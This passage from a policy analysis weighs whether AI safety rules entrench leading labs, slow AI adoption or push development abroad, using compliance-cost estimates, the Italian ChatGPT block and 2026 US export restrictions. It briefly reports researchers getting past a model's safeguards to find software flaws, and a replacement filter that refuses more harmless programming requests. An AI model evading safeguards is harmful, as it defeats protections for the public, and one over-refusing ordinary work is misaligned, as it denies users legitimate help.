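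The 5.7% figure itself doesn't carry over to AI. Thousands of French companies have close to 50 employees, while only a few developers are near the AI thresholds at any time. Aghion and colleagues note that the clustering is easier to see in France than elsewhere because France enforces its labour laws strictly. A developer that stays below a compute threshold by training more efficiently may not have given up any progress, although it may have built a dangerous model that the rule doesn't cover.

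### Compliance costs by firm size in the United States

In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic estimated what American employers spend on compliance, which the French study doesn't measure. They combined data on the jobs in each workplace with descriptions of the tasks those jobs involve to calculate the share of the wage bill that went to complying with government rules. That share averaged 1.34% from 2002 to 2014.

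The share that workplaces spent rose with size up to about 500 employees and then fell. If only fixed costs mattered, the smallest workplaces would have spent the largest share. Small workplaces may spend less because of exemptions and lighter enforcement, while large ones can spread fixed costs over more staff. The earlier example of a rule with a size exemption produced the same pattern.

Small firms may bear a heavier burden than the average, however. The average includes the wages of a company's own staff but not the fees of outside lawyers, on whom a startup is more likely to rely, or the profit lost on products that never reached the market. It also combines every kind of regulation, from taxes to workplace safety, so it can't be used to predict the cost of a particular AI rule.

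The finding suggests looking beyond the smallest AI startups to mid-sized challengers, which have a few hundred employees and models large enough to fall under a rule. SB 53 partly protects these companies by requiring safety plans only from developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A rule that imposed broad duties and exempted only very small firms would give them nearly the same duties as the leading labs, with far less revenue to pay for compliance.

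## Whether AI safety rules protect the leading labs

A safety rule helps the leading labs compete if compliance takes a larger share of their challengers' budgets than of their own. The effect therefore depends on which developers a rule covers and how much they must spend to comply. We have rough estimates of both for disclosure rules, and less reliable ones for the EU AI Act.

### Which developers cross the thresholds

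Few developers publish how much computation they use, so researchers estimate it from hardware, training time or test scores. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, has listed 33 models that probably used at least 10^25 operations, the threshold for the upper tier of the EU AI Act. The list runs to about mid-2025 and covers 12 developers, including Google, OpenAI and other large companies, but also the French company Mistral and the American startup Inflection. Only two models, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5 × 10^26), had estimates above 10^26, the threshold in California and New York.

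The largest models have grown since then. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimates that training Anthropic's Mythos 5, and possibly OpenAI's GPT-5.5, took about 1.3 × 10^27 operations, 13 times SB 53's threshold. Google has enough hardware to have crossed the threshold too. SB 53 therefore probably covers every company that most people would call a leading lab.

Reaching either threshold is expensive. The European Commission estimates that a training run of 10^25 operations costs tens of millions of euros. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites an estimate of $41 million for GPT-4, which used about twice as many operations. The researchers Heim and Koessler estimated that a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million in mid-2024. These figures cover only the final run, and developers also pay for staff and many experiments.

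The EU's upper tier has no revenue test, so it is more likely than SB 53 to burden a challenger. Mistral Large 2 was trained with about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, which is over the EU's threshold and far below California's. A challenger that crossed California's threshold would still avoid most of SB 53's duties if its revenue were below $500 million. But SB 53 also counts the revenue of affiliates, and Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* warns that these could include major investors. A lab with sales of $50 million might then need a full safety plan because a large technology company had invested in it.

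### Why a fixed threshold catches more developers over time

As computing gets cheaper, more companies can afford a training run of any given size. A run of 10^26 operations would have cost almost $200 million at GPT-4's cost per operation, while Heim and Koessler estimated $70 million for 2024. The two estimates may use different methods, but the cost has clearly fallen. If it halved every two years from 2024, the same run would cost about $9 million in 2030.

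Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts the number of notable models above 10^26 operations.

| Scenario | By the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 |

The 235 models would come from about 85 developers if each developer averaged almost three, as the 12 on the mid-2025 list did. Most of these models would be well behind the best. In the median scenario, only 11 models released in 2030 use more than a tenth of the computation used for that year's largest model.

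The EU already faces this problem. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice was written on the assumption that only 5 to 15 companies would have upper-tier duties. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of additional models would probably cross the threshold within months. The Commission can raise the threshold without a new law, but had not committed to doing so. In California, only the legislature can change the threshold, although a state department must recommend updates every year.

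A government could instead tie the threshold to the largest existing model. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) describes a version in which a regulator sets the threshold every three months at a tenth of the computation used to train the largest model. The duties would then continue to apply only to the leading labs and their closest challengers. However, a model that could help someone build a weapon remains dangerous after better models appear, and a moving threshold would eventually exempt new models with the same abilities.

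Computation is also an imperfect measure of which labs lead. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 used more training data than any earlier model, yet testers didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at Governor Newsom's request, advises against relying on training computation alone, partly because developers now use more of their computing power when a model answers questions. An efficient challenger could match the leaders while staying exempt from the rules, which is the opposite of what critics predict.

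### What a disclosure rule costs

The closest official estimate for a disclosure rule is for one that the US Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. It would have required developers of very large models to report to the department every quarter. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, explains that the department expected up to 15 companies to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each. At $100.61 an hour, the wage that a Californian study used for lawyers, that comes to about $33,500 per company per year.

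Trade groups called the estimate far too low. One executive put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year, although her company makes cryptocurrency payment tools for shops and has no obvious experience of training large models. The table below shows the official estimate and her highest figure as shares of four budgets. The $1 billion budget is the amount Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted a leading model would cost to train in 2024, and the $5 million budget is hypothetical.

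| Developer | Budget | Share at $33,500 | Share at $815,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading lab, one large training run | $1 billion | 0.003% | 0.08% |
| Developer at SB 53's revenue threshold | $500 million | 0.007% | 0.16% |
| Challenger, one run of 10^26 operations | $70 million | 0.05% | 1.2% |
| Small developer, if the rule covered it | $5 million | 0.7% | 16% |

As under the GDPR, the smaller company pays a larger share of its revenue. But even under the pessimistic estimate, the challenger would spend less than the 2% of revenue that a small firm might have spent on the GDPR. The small developer pays nothing because it is exempt.

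SB 53 requires more than quarterly reports, so it may cost more. If compliance cost $10 million a year, as in the earlier example, the challenger would spend 14% of its budget on it. The revenue test therefore matters a great deal, because it can protect challengers from such costs. The rule on affiliates is worrying because it could remove that protection from the challengers with the richest backers.

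### Where the €400,000 and 17% figures come from

Estimates for broad-duty rules vary more. Rinehart reports official figures for two sets of Californian privacy rules that resemble parts of the EU AI Act. A company would spend $6,768 in the first year on assessing risks and up to $32,810 on letting people opt out of automated decisions. The total is up to 0.8% of a $5 million budget, and it falls by at least 70% in later years. Rinehart also had three AI models estimate the work, and two of the estimates for the risk assessments were several times the official hours. These estimates are guesses, not measurements, but the gap is a reason to check the official figures.

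Two estimates of the cost of complying with the EU AI Act are often repeated. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) says that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 or, put differently, add up to 17% to development costs. Both figures can describe the same project only if it costs about €2.4 million to develop. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) credits the 17% to a 2021 paper by Laurer and co-authors and the €400,000 to a 2024 paper by Koh and co-authors, and adds that the €400,000 applies only to some types of AI system.

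The 17% figure comes from a study that the Commission ordered before it proposed the Act. The study estimated that compliance would add about €29,000 to the cost of a high-risk system that cost €170,000 to develop. Laurer and co-authors explained that 17% was the maximum, for a developer that wasn't already doing any of the required work.

The €400,000 is close to another estimate in the same study, for a company without a quality management system, which would pay up to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to run it. The company would need only one system however many AI products it sold, and a manufacturer of medical devices would probably already have one.

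Both figures therefore describe high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants. They don't cover ordinary chatbots or the duties for general-purpose models, which legislators added later. They also predate the Digital Omnibus, which eased some of the duties for small firms. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers those changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU mainly gave itself more time.

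A startup with a budget of €5 million that builds everything from scratch would spend 8% of it (€400,000) on compliance in the first year and 1.4% (€71,000) in later years. A lab with a budget of €1 billion would spend 0.04% and then 0.007%. If these estimates are roughly right, the high-risk rules could burden some startups more than the GDPR did.

But large companies don't necessarily see the rules as protection. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports that European banks welcomed the delay. A bank that expected the rules to keep out small competitors would have had some reason to regret the delay.

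### Approval queues and standards

An approval rule could protect the leading labs even if applying cost nothing, because a developer can't sell a model while it waits for approval. A leading lab can cover its expenses during the wait by selling its existing products. A challenger whose only product is under review has no sales, so if it spends $5 million a month, it loses $10 million during a two-month review.

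Under an approval rule, the length of the wait depends on how many staff the regulator has. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models before release and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers don't have to wait for permission, so this is not an approval rule. The unit that does the evaluations had only 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If each review took four people two months, the unit could finish 54 a year. That would be enough for a handful of leading labs, but a queue would form if hundreds of models crossed the threshold.

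Labs with large policy teams might also get through the review queue faster, since they know what the regulator wants. But if AI reviews resembled those for medical devices, the leading labs would face much of the delay, because they would be the first to seek approval for new kinds of systems.

A rule can also favour companies whose existing practices it adopts. SB 53 lets developers publish the required information in a system card, the technical report that leading labs commonly release with a new model. A lab that already writes system cards may need to add only a few pages, while a challenger that has never written one has to start from scratch. The law also requires large developers to describe how they use "industry-consensus best practices", and the leading labs have the most influence over what those are. This advantage is probably modest under a disclosure rule, because a challenger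 can read the leaders' published plans and copy their structure.

Agreements between the labs could matter more. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Amodei asked for outside evaluators and for an antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate on safety. Antitrust law normally stops competitors from agreeing to hold back products. A waiver that let labs share test results would do little harm to competition. Letting them agree on when to release models could slow the race between them, which is the purpose, but it could also make each lab's share of the market more secure.

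### Startups that build on the labs' models

Most AI startups don't train large models. They pay a lab for access to one and build a product on top, so a lab could pass its compliance costs on to them. A lab with $10 billion in revenue and $10 million in compliance costs (invented but plausible numbers) would have to raise its prices by 0.1% to cover them. A startup that pays the lab $1 million a year would pay another $1,000. Higher prices are therefore a minor concern under a disclosure rule.

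Legal risk could matter more, as it may have when websites dropped small suppliers after the GDPR. SB 53 puts no duties on a lab's customers, but the EU's high-risk rules put some on businesses that use AI.

*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models how regulation divides profits between a lab and the companies that build on its AI model. The paper assumes that one lab sells to two competing companies, such as two makers of AI legal assistants. They pay the lab to train its model further on their own data, which is called fine-tuning, and pay again each time they use it.

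When a policy makes the two companies compete harder on quality, consumers always gain and the lab's profit rises, but the two companies' profits fall. This is probably because they improve their products by buying more from the lab. Policies that promote price competition can instead raise the two companies' profits and lower the lab's.

The model covers competition policy and subsidies, not safety rules. A safety rule could have a similar effect if it required startups to test and retrain their products more, because the lab would sell them the extra computing. But the model has only one lab, and if several labs competed for the startups' business, each would find it harder to keep the extra profit.

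A lab also loses customers when a rule drives startups out of business. It gains only if the startups' users switch to the lab's own products, so its interest in burdensome rules for startups is less obvious than people who accuse labs of protectionism assume.

### Limits on open-weight models

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, limit what the leading labs can charge, because a customer who finds their prices too high can run a free model instead. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. If a rule delayed open releases by another six months, that gap would roughly double.

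SB 53 imposes no such delay. Its definition of deployment includes letting others copy or modify a model, so open and closed developers owe the same reports. An approval rule could treat them differently. If a regulator approved a model only if it refused to help with weapons, the same model might pass as a closed product but fail as an open one, because users of an open model can remove its safeguards and the developer can't recall the copies. A closed lab can monitor its users and fix a failure after release.

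A rule restricting open models would probably protect the leading labs more than paperwork requirements would, and it would also hurt startups that use open models to avoid the labs' prices. It might still be justified, because anyone can keep and run a copy of an open model, which helps competition but makes a dangerous model impossible to withdraw. A government could limit the harm to competition by restricting only models with specific dangerous abilities.

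### AI startups after the EU proposed its AI Act

The one direct measurement of how the AI Act affected the number of new AI startups is weak. For a master's thesis finished in December 2025, two students in Italy used Crunchbase data on more than 55,000 AI startups founded between 2005 and 2023. They compared the EU with the United States before and after April 2021, when the Commission proposed the Act. The number of new AI startups in the EU fell significantly relative to the number in the United States. The GDPR had only a slight and temporary effect on AI startups.

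The data end before the Act became law in August 2024, so the thesis can only measure a reaction to the proposal. Founders may well have reacted, as investors in consumer startups seem to have done before GDPR enforcement began. But ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the boom that followed centred on the United States. If the boom led American founders to start more AI companies, the method would show a relative European decline even if the Act had deterred nobody. As in the first GDPR investment study, delays in Crunchbase's European data could also exaggerate the fall.

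Comparing European startups in high-risk fields, such as hiring, with those in other fields would avoid much of this problem. But even a reliably measured fall in the number of startups wouldn't show that the leading labs had gained, because most of the missing companies would have been the labs' customers rather than their competitors.

### The accusation of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation to serve itself at the public's expense. Critics usually mean that established companies ask for strict rules to keep out new ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, invited this suspicion in May 2023 when he proposed to the US Senate that an agency license the most capable models. A few weeks later, the venture investor Marc Andreessen argued that AI executives stood to profit from a government-protected cartel. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White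 House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators and of harming startups. Vice President Vance had hinted at the same motive in Paris.

The leading labs haven't supported most of the strict bills, which suggests that they don't want strict rules as a barrier. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have set up a state board to oversee developers and required safety protocols before training began. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. After the bill was amended, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Newsom vetoed it. Anthropic then supported the much narrower SB 53, while several technology trade groups opposed it or demanded changes, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

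Anthropic's own proposal for a federal law is also hard to read as a barrier to challengers. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates found it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which would protect a challenger's release as much as Anthropic's. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording. The bill is consistent with a company wanting light, uniform duties close to what it already does.

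Wei, Ezell and colleagues point out in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* that companies can capture regulation by weakening it as well as by tightening it. Either is capture if the public loses by it. In early 2024 they conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts, none of whom worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Most feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Some described attempts to raise the EU's compute threshold, so that it covered fewer models, and to widen its exemption for open-source AI.

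Challengers to the leading labs also lobby. Cédric O, a former French minister who co-founded Mistral, pressed for a provision that would have exempted the company from requirements of the AI Act.

Only three interviews touched on using regulation to affect competition. One expert thought AI companies weren't trying to create regulatory barriers because they had yet to turn their products into successful businesses. That reason no longer holds, since Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026) puts AI companies' combined annual revenue at tens of billions of dollars. Another expert said that such barriers don't matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. This is still true for companies that train the largest models, but not for startups that build on those models. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want their existing practices written into law so that competitors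 have to match them.

Wei and colleagues also asked how companies influence policy. Experts named agenda-setting in 15 interviews and direct advocacy in 13. A company sets the agenda when, for example, it hosts a workshop for officials on which AI risks matter most, or publishes a safety policy that legislators then treat as a model. Experts named the funding of academic research in ten interviews and companies' control over information about their own systems in nine. Industry hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023. The interview counts reflect which channels experts noticed, and none of these figures measures how far companies changed any law. Most of the experts didn't think that companies had already captured American AI policy.

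The accusers also have interests. Andreessen's firm invests in AI startups and announced in 2023 that it would fund political candidates who opposed regulation it considered misguided. Wei and colleagues cite the firm among the companies whose accusations of capture seem self-serving. The accusation could still be correct, just as a safety rule can be sound even if a leading lab asks for it. Checking which companies bear a rule's costs is a better way to tell whether it protects the leading labs than looking at motives.

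Supporters of disclosure rules reply that the exemptions put the burden on the leading labs, and SB 53's history supports this. When legislators raised the bill's revenue threshold, they freed mid-sized challengers from writing safety plans but did not relieve the largest labs. Dropping the independent audits did save the largest labs money. Both changes weakened the law, but neither made it harder for a new company to compete.

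This reply will become less convincing if the compute threshold stays at 10^26 operations while computing gets cheaper, particularly for challengers that have, or whose backers have, more than $500 million in revenue. California's first official recommendations on updating its definitions are due by 1 January 2027. If the leading labs then lobby to keep smaller competitors covered, that will be better evidence of protectionism than their support for SB 53 was.

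## Whether AI safety rules slow the spread of AI

A law can slow the spread of AI by delaying a model's release everywhere, by keeping a product out of one region, or by making people and businesses slower to use what is already on sale. Critics often treat these as one effect, but they differ in size and in who loses. Suppose 100 million people would use a new model throughout its first year, which makes 1,200 million user-months. (The numbers are invented.)

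| Effect of the law | Example | User-months lost |
|---|---|---|
| Later release | Everyone gets the model one month late | 100 million (8%) |
| Unavailability in one region | A region with a fifth of the users goes without it all year | 240 million (20%) |
| Slower adoption | 10% fewer people use it all year | 120 million (10%) |

The real loss is usually smaller, because most people can keep using an older model in the meantime and lose only the difference between it and the new one. A law can also stop a product from being made at all, as the GDPR may have done to many apps, and none of these measures would include that loss.

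### Italy's block on ChatGPT

The best-studied case of a region losing access to AI happened under the GDPR. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ruled that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models, and blocked ChatGPT. OpenAI restored access about four weeks later, after responding to the authority's concerns. Almost no one expected the order, so people in Italy had no time to prepare, and researchers could compare them with people in neighbouring countries.

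Programmers were an obvious group to study because GitHub, a website where they store and share code, publicly records much of their work. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. In the first two working days of Italy's block on ChatGPT, Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation were 1.2 percentage points less likely to publish a finished piece of software on a given day, a fall of half from the usual 2.4%. The fall had disappeared by the third working day, and their total activity never clearly changed.

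The study's revised version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), reached a different conclusion. It added Spain, expanded the sample to over 36,000 users and compared the four working days before the block with the four after. Overall output did not clearly change, but users closed fewer issues, which are reports of bugs or tasks to be done. The share who closed one on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, about a third of the 1.4% average. Less experienced programmers, those with accounts opened in 2017 or later, became about 8% more likely to produce something on a given day, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT's wrong answers had been slowing these users down, though ChatGPT may instead have distracted them.

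*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covers a much longer period, from eight weeks before the four-week block to four weeks after it. It uses data on 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal. When Italians lost ChatGPT, their productivity, measured by new projects, code changes and proposed changes, fell by 6.4%, and their use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. When access returned, they took part in 9.6% more code reviews and discussions. Beginners' productivity depended most on ChatGPT, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky found the opposite.

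The length of the studies may explain some of this disagreement. A programmer can often finish this week's work without help and get stuck on next week's, and the benefit to beginners was already shrinking after two days. But a longer study also picks up more of the other events in Italy that spring, and their effects are hard to separate from the block's because it affected only one country. The 6.4% is probably the better estimate of how much losing ChatGPT for a month hurt programmers in 2023. Losing AI today would probably harm them much more, because they now hand over whole tasks to it.

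Investors reacted far more strongly than programmers. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that during Italy's ChatGPT ban, shares of Italian firms more exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse than those of less exposed firms. Smaller and newer firms suffered most. *A cautionary tale* (2023), an article from WashU, where some of the research was done, suggested that the ban might be the strongest evidence so far of ChatGPT's effect on business.

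However, the 9% is too large to be the cost of a month without ChatGPT. If a company is worth 15 times its annual profit, losing an entire month's profit would lower its value by only about 0.6%. The result is therefore better evidence of investors' fears than of the block's cost. Investors may have feared that the block would last for years or extend to other AI tools, though the shares may have fallen for unrelated reasons.

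A later paper by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, compared Italian financial analysts with foreign analysts who covered the same companies, which removes the effect of any news about the companies themselves. During the block, the Italians issued fewer earnings forecasts and, according to software that detects AI-written text, used less AI. So the block did reduce the use of AI, at least in this profession.

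Some people got around Italy's block on ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped in Italy relative to a weighted mix of other EU countries. So did the use of Tor, a network that hides where its users are. Neither figure shows how many people regained access to ChatGPT. Many employers forbid these tools, so the block probably affected people more at work than at home. Programmers could also keep using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant that the order didn't cover. If many people switched to other AI tools or evaded the block, the studies understate how much people would have lost without any AI. Bonabi and colleagues argue that this hardly affected their results.

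A sudden one-month block is a poor model for a permanent rule. People who lose a tool overnight have to rearrange their work, while a rule announced two years ahead gives developers time to change their product and customers time to choose a supplier that complies. This makes the block look more harmful than a rule would be. But the block also misses some of the harm a permanent rule could do, because people can put off some tasks for a month but not for years, and a month is too short for anyone to give up on founding a company. The studies also measure what happens when people can't use a product at all, whereas most AI safety rules let them use it as long as its developer meets certain requirements. In Italy, the block ended once OpenAI had done enough to satisfy the authority.

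### Products held back from the EU

Since 2024, some companies have held back AI products from the EU even though no regulator blocked those products. They have mostly cited competition and privacy law.

| Announced | Product | Law blamed | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Meta AI | Privacy | The Irish regulator had asked Meta to delay training on Europeans' public posts |
| June 2024 | Apple Intelligence | Competition | Uncertainty about what the law required |
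| September 2025 | Live Translation on Apple's AirPods | Competition | The feature first had to work with other companies' devices |
| June 2026 | Siri AI on iPhones and iPads | Competition | Rival assistants would get unsafe access to users' data and apps |

Neither company blamed the AI Act in these cases. But four products from two companies are far too few to tell how often each law causes delays.

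The competition law is the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which the EU passed in 2022 to stop the largest technology companies from shutting out rivals. Apple first cited it just after announcing the features, when it said EU users were unlikely to get them in 2024, according to DW's *Apple delays release of new AI features in Europe* (2024). In *The Digital Markets Act’s impacts on EU users* (2025), Apple gave a more specific reason for delaying Live Translation. It said it would break the law if it offered the feature to its own customers before making it work on other companies' products.

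The dispute over Siri AI, a new version of Apple's voice assistant, is more serious because Apple has given no launch date. Apple says in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that the European Commission would require it to let any rival assistant read messages, make purchases and control other apps. Apple proposed an intermediary program that would give rivals safer access, and wanted to launch Siri AI while introducing the program over 18 months. It says the Commission refused.

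Apple wants the DMA changed, so it has a reason to blame the law for a delay it could have avoided. In *Apple wants Europe to blink*, Hart (2026) reports the EU's reply that nothing is stopping Apple from launching. Both sides could be right, since Apple could presumably launch if it opened the iPhone on the Commission's terms. The law would then have made launching more burdensome, and Apple would have decided that the launch wasn't worth the burden.

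Apple's plans for the Mac give some support to its claim that the DMA was the reason. Europeans will be able to use Siri AI on Macs, where the GDPR and the AI Act apply just as they do on phones. If either law were the main obstacle, Apple would probably have held back the Mac version too.

The DMA could also help AI spread. Bruegel's *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from a Brussels think tank, argues that the law gives regulators the tools to stop one company from dominating consumer AI. The paper's main concern is the phone access currently reserved for Gemini, Google's assistant. If the Commission opened phones to every assistant, Europeans might get Apple's assistant later but have more alternatives, a benefit that a count of delayed launches would miss.

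These delays are weak evidence about the effects of AI safety rules, because a law like SB 53 doesn't require a company to open its products to competitors. They do show that a company may keep a product out of a market of 450 million people rather than change it. The AI Act's high-risk rules could have the same effect, because they apply to the product itself. If they do, we should see it after December 2027 in areas such as hiring software.

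### The American restrictions of June 2026

The United States has no approval rule, but in June 2026 its government delayed two of the world's most advanced AI releases. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department restricted both by letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreigner access, including its own foreign employees.

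The directive restricted foreigners' access, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Customers could still use the company's older models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it find software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the risk was small because several less capable models could find the same flaws. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, and the government hasn't published its own evidence. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned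 the next day after a 19-day absence.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 met a similar obstacle before its release, when the US government asked the company to restrict the model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request to an American AI company before a launch. On 26 June, OpenAI gave access only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said the company didn't want this process to become the norm because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. After more government testing, OpenAI scheduled the general release for 9 July, 13 days after the preview.

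Accounts differ on whether the government had approved the model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted a source saying that the administration had given OpenAI its approval. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted", and pointed out that President Trump's executive order of 2 June rules out mandatory licensing. But OpenAI's main competitor had just lost its best model overnight, so OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as an order. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the arrangement voluntary in name only.

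Delays of 19 and 13 days are short, about 5% and 4% of a model's competitive life if that lasts a year. By comparison, a new kind of medical device waited an extra 7.2 months for approval. An approval process for AI can evidently be quick when the government makes it a priority. But these were two of the most closely watched products in the world, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer the testers' questions. A smaller developer in a queue of 50 models would probably wait longer.

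The way the government acted did more damage than the length of the delays. Withdrawing a model interrupts work that already depends on it, as the Italian block did, while a test before release makes customers wait for something new. Companies also couldn't predict what the government would object to. S&P Global (2026) reports that the official in charge of export controls told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order against Anthropic and didn't need to. The administration reportedly finished a framework for future releases in early August, but Conner (2026) noted in October, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, that it was still unpublished, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered.

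A law with published tests and deadlines would avoid much of this uncertainty, so the events of June are better evidence about improvised approval than about a bill such as the MONITOR Act. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe models if the law sets out a fair and transparent process.

Safety rules can also make models less useful. Anthropic's new filter blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so Fable 5 came back slightly less useful than before. If a regulator's tests reward caution, developers may release models on time that refuse too much, and a researcher who looked only at launch dates would miss this effect.

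### Medical AI and the AI Act

Medicine should be one of the first fields where the EU AI Act slows the spread of AI, because medical software must comply with both the Act and the existing device rules. Graham and Nur Akcan (2026), in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, used six years of data on approved AI devices, patents and venture funding to compare the periods before and after the EU announced the Act. They found no sustained, statistically significant change except in the OECD data, where the averages for EU and non-EU countries differed.

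This is mildly reassuring, especially since critics had predicted a fall in approvals. But the Act's duties for AI in medical devices don't start until August 2028, so companies could react only to the prospect of them. Devices also take years to develop, so many of those approved soon after the announcement must already have been in development. A moderate effect could easily not show up in the data yet.

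### Adoption and trust

Official surveys of business AI use in Europe and America count different things, so their similar results don't prove that European law does no harm to adoption. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, put the share of businesses using AI at 20% in 2025, leaving out those with fewer than ten employees. The US Census Bureau's figure at the end of that year was about 18%, from a survey that includes these smaller businesses and asks only about the previous two weeks.

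Differences in AI use within the EU are much larger. According to Eurostat, about 42% of businesses in Denmark used AI and about 5% in Romania, although the GDPR applies in both countries. Income, skills and the mix of industries must account for most of that gap. These factors also differ between Europe and America, so even perfectly matched surveys couldn't isolate the effect of the law.

Surveys that ask firms directly about the law have a different weakness. Martin and von Grafenstein report that 52% of German firms told Bitkom in 2024 that the GDPR obstructed their use of AI, up from 34% a year or two earlier. The 34% matches the share that reported failed or abandoned AI projects in Bitkom's 2023 survey. If the figure comes from that survey, some of the rise may be due to the milder question in 2024, because a law can obstruct a project without stopping it. Neither figure shows how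 many firms would be using AI without the GDPR.

There is firmer evidence from American medicine that a privacy law can slow adoption. Martin and von Grafenstein cite three studies that found state privacy laws held back medical technologies that rely on data, which harmed patients' health. This harm is serious, but the finding applies mainly to AI rules that restrict data.

A law could also speed up adoption if it made people trust AI more, as supporters of regulation often argue. There is little evidence for this, and the one study of the GDPR's effect on trust found no increase. In Bitkom's 2024 survey, 44% of respondents said the GDPR gave them legal certainty about AI, which might encourage a cautious firm to adopt it. Preparing for the GDPR may also have helped a few large American financial companies adopt AI.

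The effect on trust probably depends on whether a rule addresses buyers' worries. A hospital choosing software to read X-rays wants to know how often the software misses tumours. SB 53 requires developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes, which is unlikely to affect the hospital's choice. The AI Act's high-risk rules are more relevant, because they require the maker to document how well the software works.

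An approval rule could reassure buyers about things they can't check themselves, as testing does for medical devices. Anthropic used the government's tests this way in June, when it announced Fable 5's return and told customers that the Commerce Department's testers considered the model's safeguards extremely strong. It is unknown whether this persuaded any hesitant buyers.

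## Whether AI safety rules move development abroad

A company can move its legal headquarters, its researchers, its computing or its fundraising to another country without moving the rest. It can also stop selling in a country, which leaves customers there without a product but moves no development. In December 2025 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, filed papers to move the official address of his AI startup Dynatomics from California to a suburb of Dallas. The company also leased 73,000 square feet of research space in Palo Alto, according to The Real Deal's *Larry Page plots Texas HQ for AI startup* (2026). Counting only headquarters would therefore show Dynatomics leaving California, even though it added research space there.

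### What a developer escapes by leaving

Developers can't escape most of the rules discussed here by moving abroad, because the rules depend on where a developer sells rather than where it is based. The AI Act covers companies that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based (EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 2*). New York's RAISE Act and the GDPR work similarly.

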